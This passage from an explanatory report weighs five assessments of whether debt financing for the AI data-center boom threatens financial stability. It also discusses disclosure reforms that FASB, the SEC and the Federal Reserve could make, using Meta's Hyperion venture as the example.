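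The headline is probably too strong about banks, since bank supervisors can examine their loans. It is more convincing about funds, insurers and the connections between them. Gomes also warns against raising interest rates to restrain the boom, because higher rates could expose hidden leverage and discourage productive investment.

| Source | Verdict | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *Financing the AI boom*, January 2026 | Risks to financial stability "appear moderate" | Written before the hyperscalers' spending doubled |
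| EPI (Bivens), data to the end of 2025 | Little sign of financial fragility that would matter to the whole economy | Data end before the cash shortfall |
| Chicago Booth (Hepp), after July 2026 | Lenders could lose up to $140 billion, mostly outside banks | Private credit total is an estimate |
| Gomes, August 2026 | Predicting a crisis "would be unwarranted", but the Fed needs better data | No estimate of possible losses |
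| Van Nieuwerburgh, March to October 2026 | "Premature" to call the risk systemic | Count of bank debt is preliminary |

None of the five assessments predicts a financial crisis, but the two most reassuring ones rely on the oldest data. When the BIS researchers wrote, they put AI investment at about 1 percent of GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure alone was on course to equal 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026, so the comparison with past booms is now less reassuring.

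The BIS researchers also found that loan prices and share prices seemed to conflict. Private credit funds charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other companies 6.1, which suggests that lenders considered them about equally risky. Share prices implied extraordinary future profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the profits. But lenders and shareholders could both be right. A lender receives the same interest whether a company does well or spectacularly well, so a company can have an average chance of default and still be very valuable to its shareholders.

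### Better disclosure as a remedy

Van Nieuwerburgh wants regulators to make the risks visible, not to stop the investment. According to 许, he made three proposals in the podcast:

- The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, could change when companies must record contingent obligations and consolidate separate entities.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, could require fuller disclosure than a few footnotes.
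- The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and other financial regulators could build a record of each major project, showing who owns it, who owes the debt, who signed the lease, who guarantees construction and the building's later value, and who would lose money if demand disappointed.

Changing the accounting rules would address the gap at Hyperion that Van Nieuwerburgh calls a "probability vacuum". He stresses that Meta followed the rules. But companies can adapt to new rules. In 2003, after the energy company Enron had hidden debts in separate entities, FASB introduced the consolidation test that applies to entities like Meta's venture, and it tightened the test after the mortgage crisis. Meta's lawyers and accountants designed the Hyperion deal with that test in mind.

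More disclosure from hyperscalers would help less than it might seem, because the bigger gap is in information about lenders. Meta's accounts already show its maximum loss on the Hyperion venture, which is almost $46 billion. But a pension fund may not know which data centers its private credit funds have financed, and a new SEC disclosure rule for Meta would not change that.

The project record is therefore the most valuable of the three proposals, and probably the hardest to carry out, because regulators would have to combine information from banks, insurers, funds and technology companies, several of which answer to different agencies. The mismatches between Anthropic's prospectus and its partners' filings show why combining that information matters.

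In October, Van Nieuwerburgh still described these measures as steps regulators could take. Some states had begun to withdraw tax breaks for data centers, which reduces the cost to taxpayers but does not show who holds the debt.

Even if regulators adopted all of the disclosure measures, lenders would have no extra equity, and investors who learned of a large concentration during a slump might sell faster. Disclosure works best while markets are calm enough for lenders to raise their prices or reduce their exposure gradually.

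The most important disagreement is whether the largest banks' exposure to data centers is closer to $250 billion or $750 billion. Regulators could settle it without the full record. They could ask those banks for their total lending to data centers, including undrawn loans and credit lines to private credit funds that finance data centers, and publish the combined figure.
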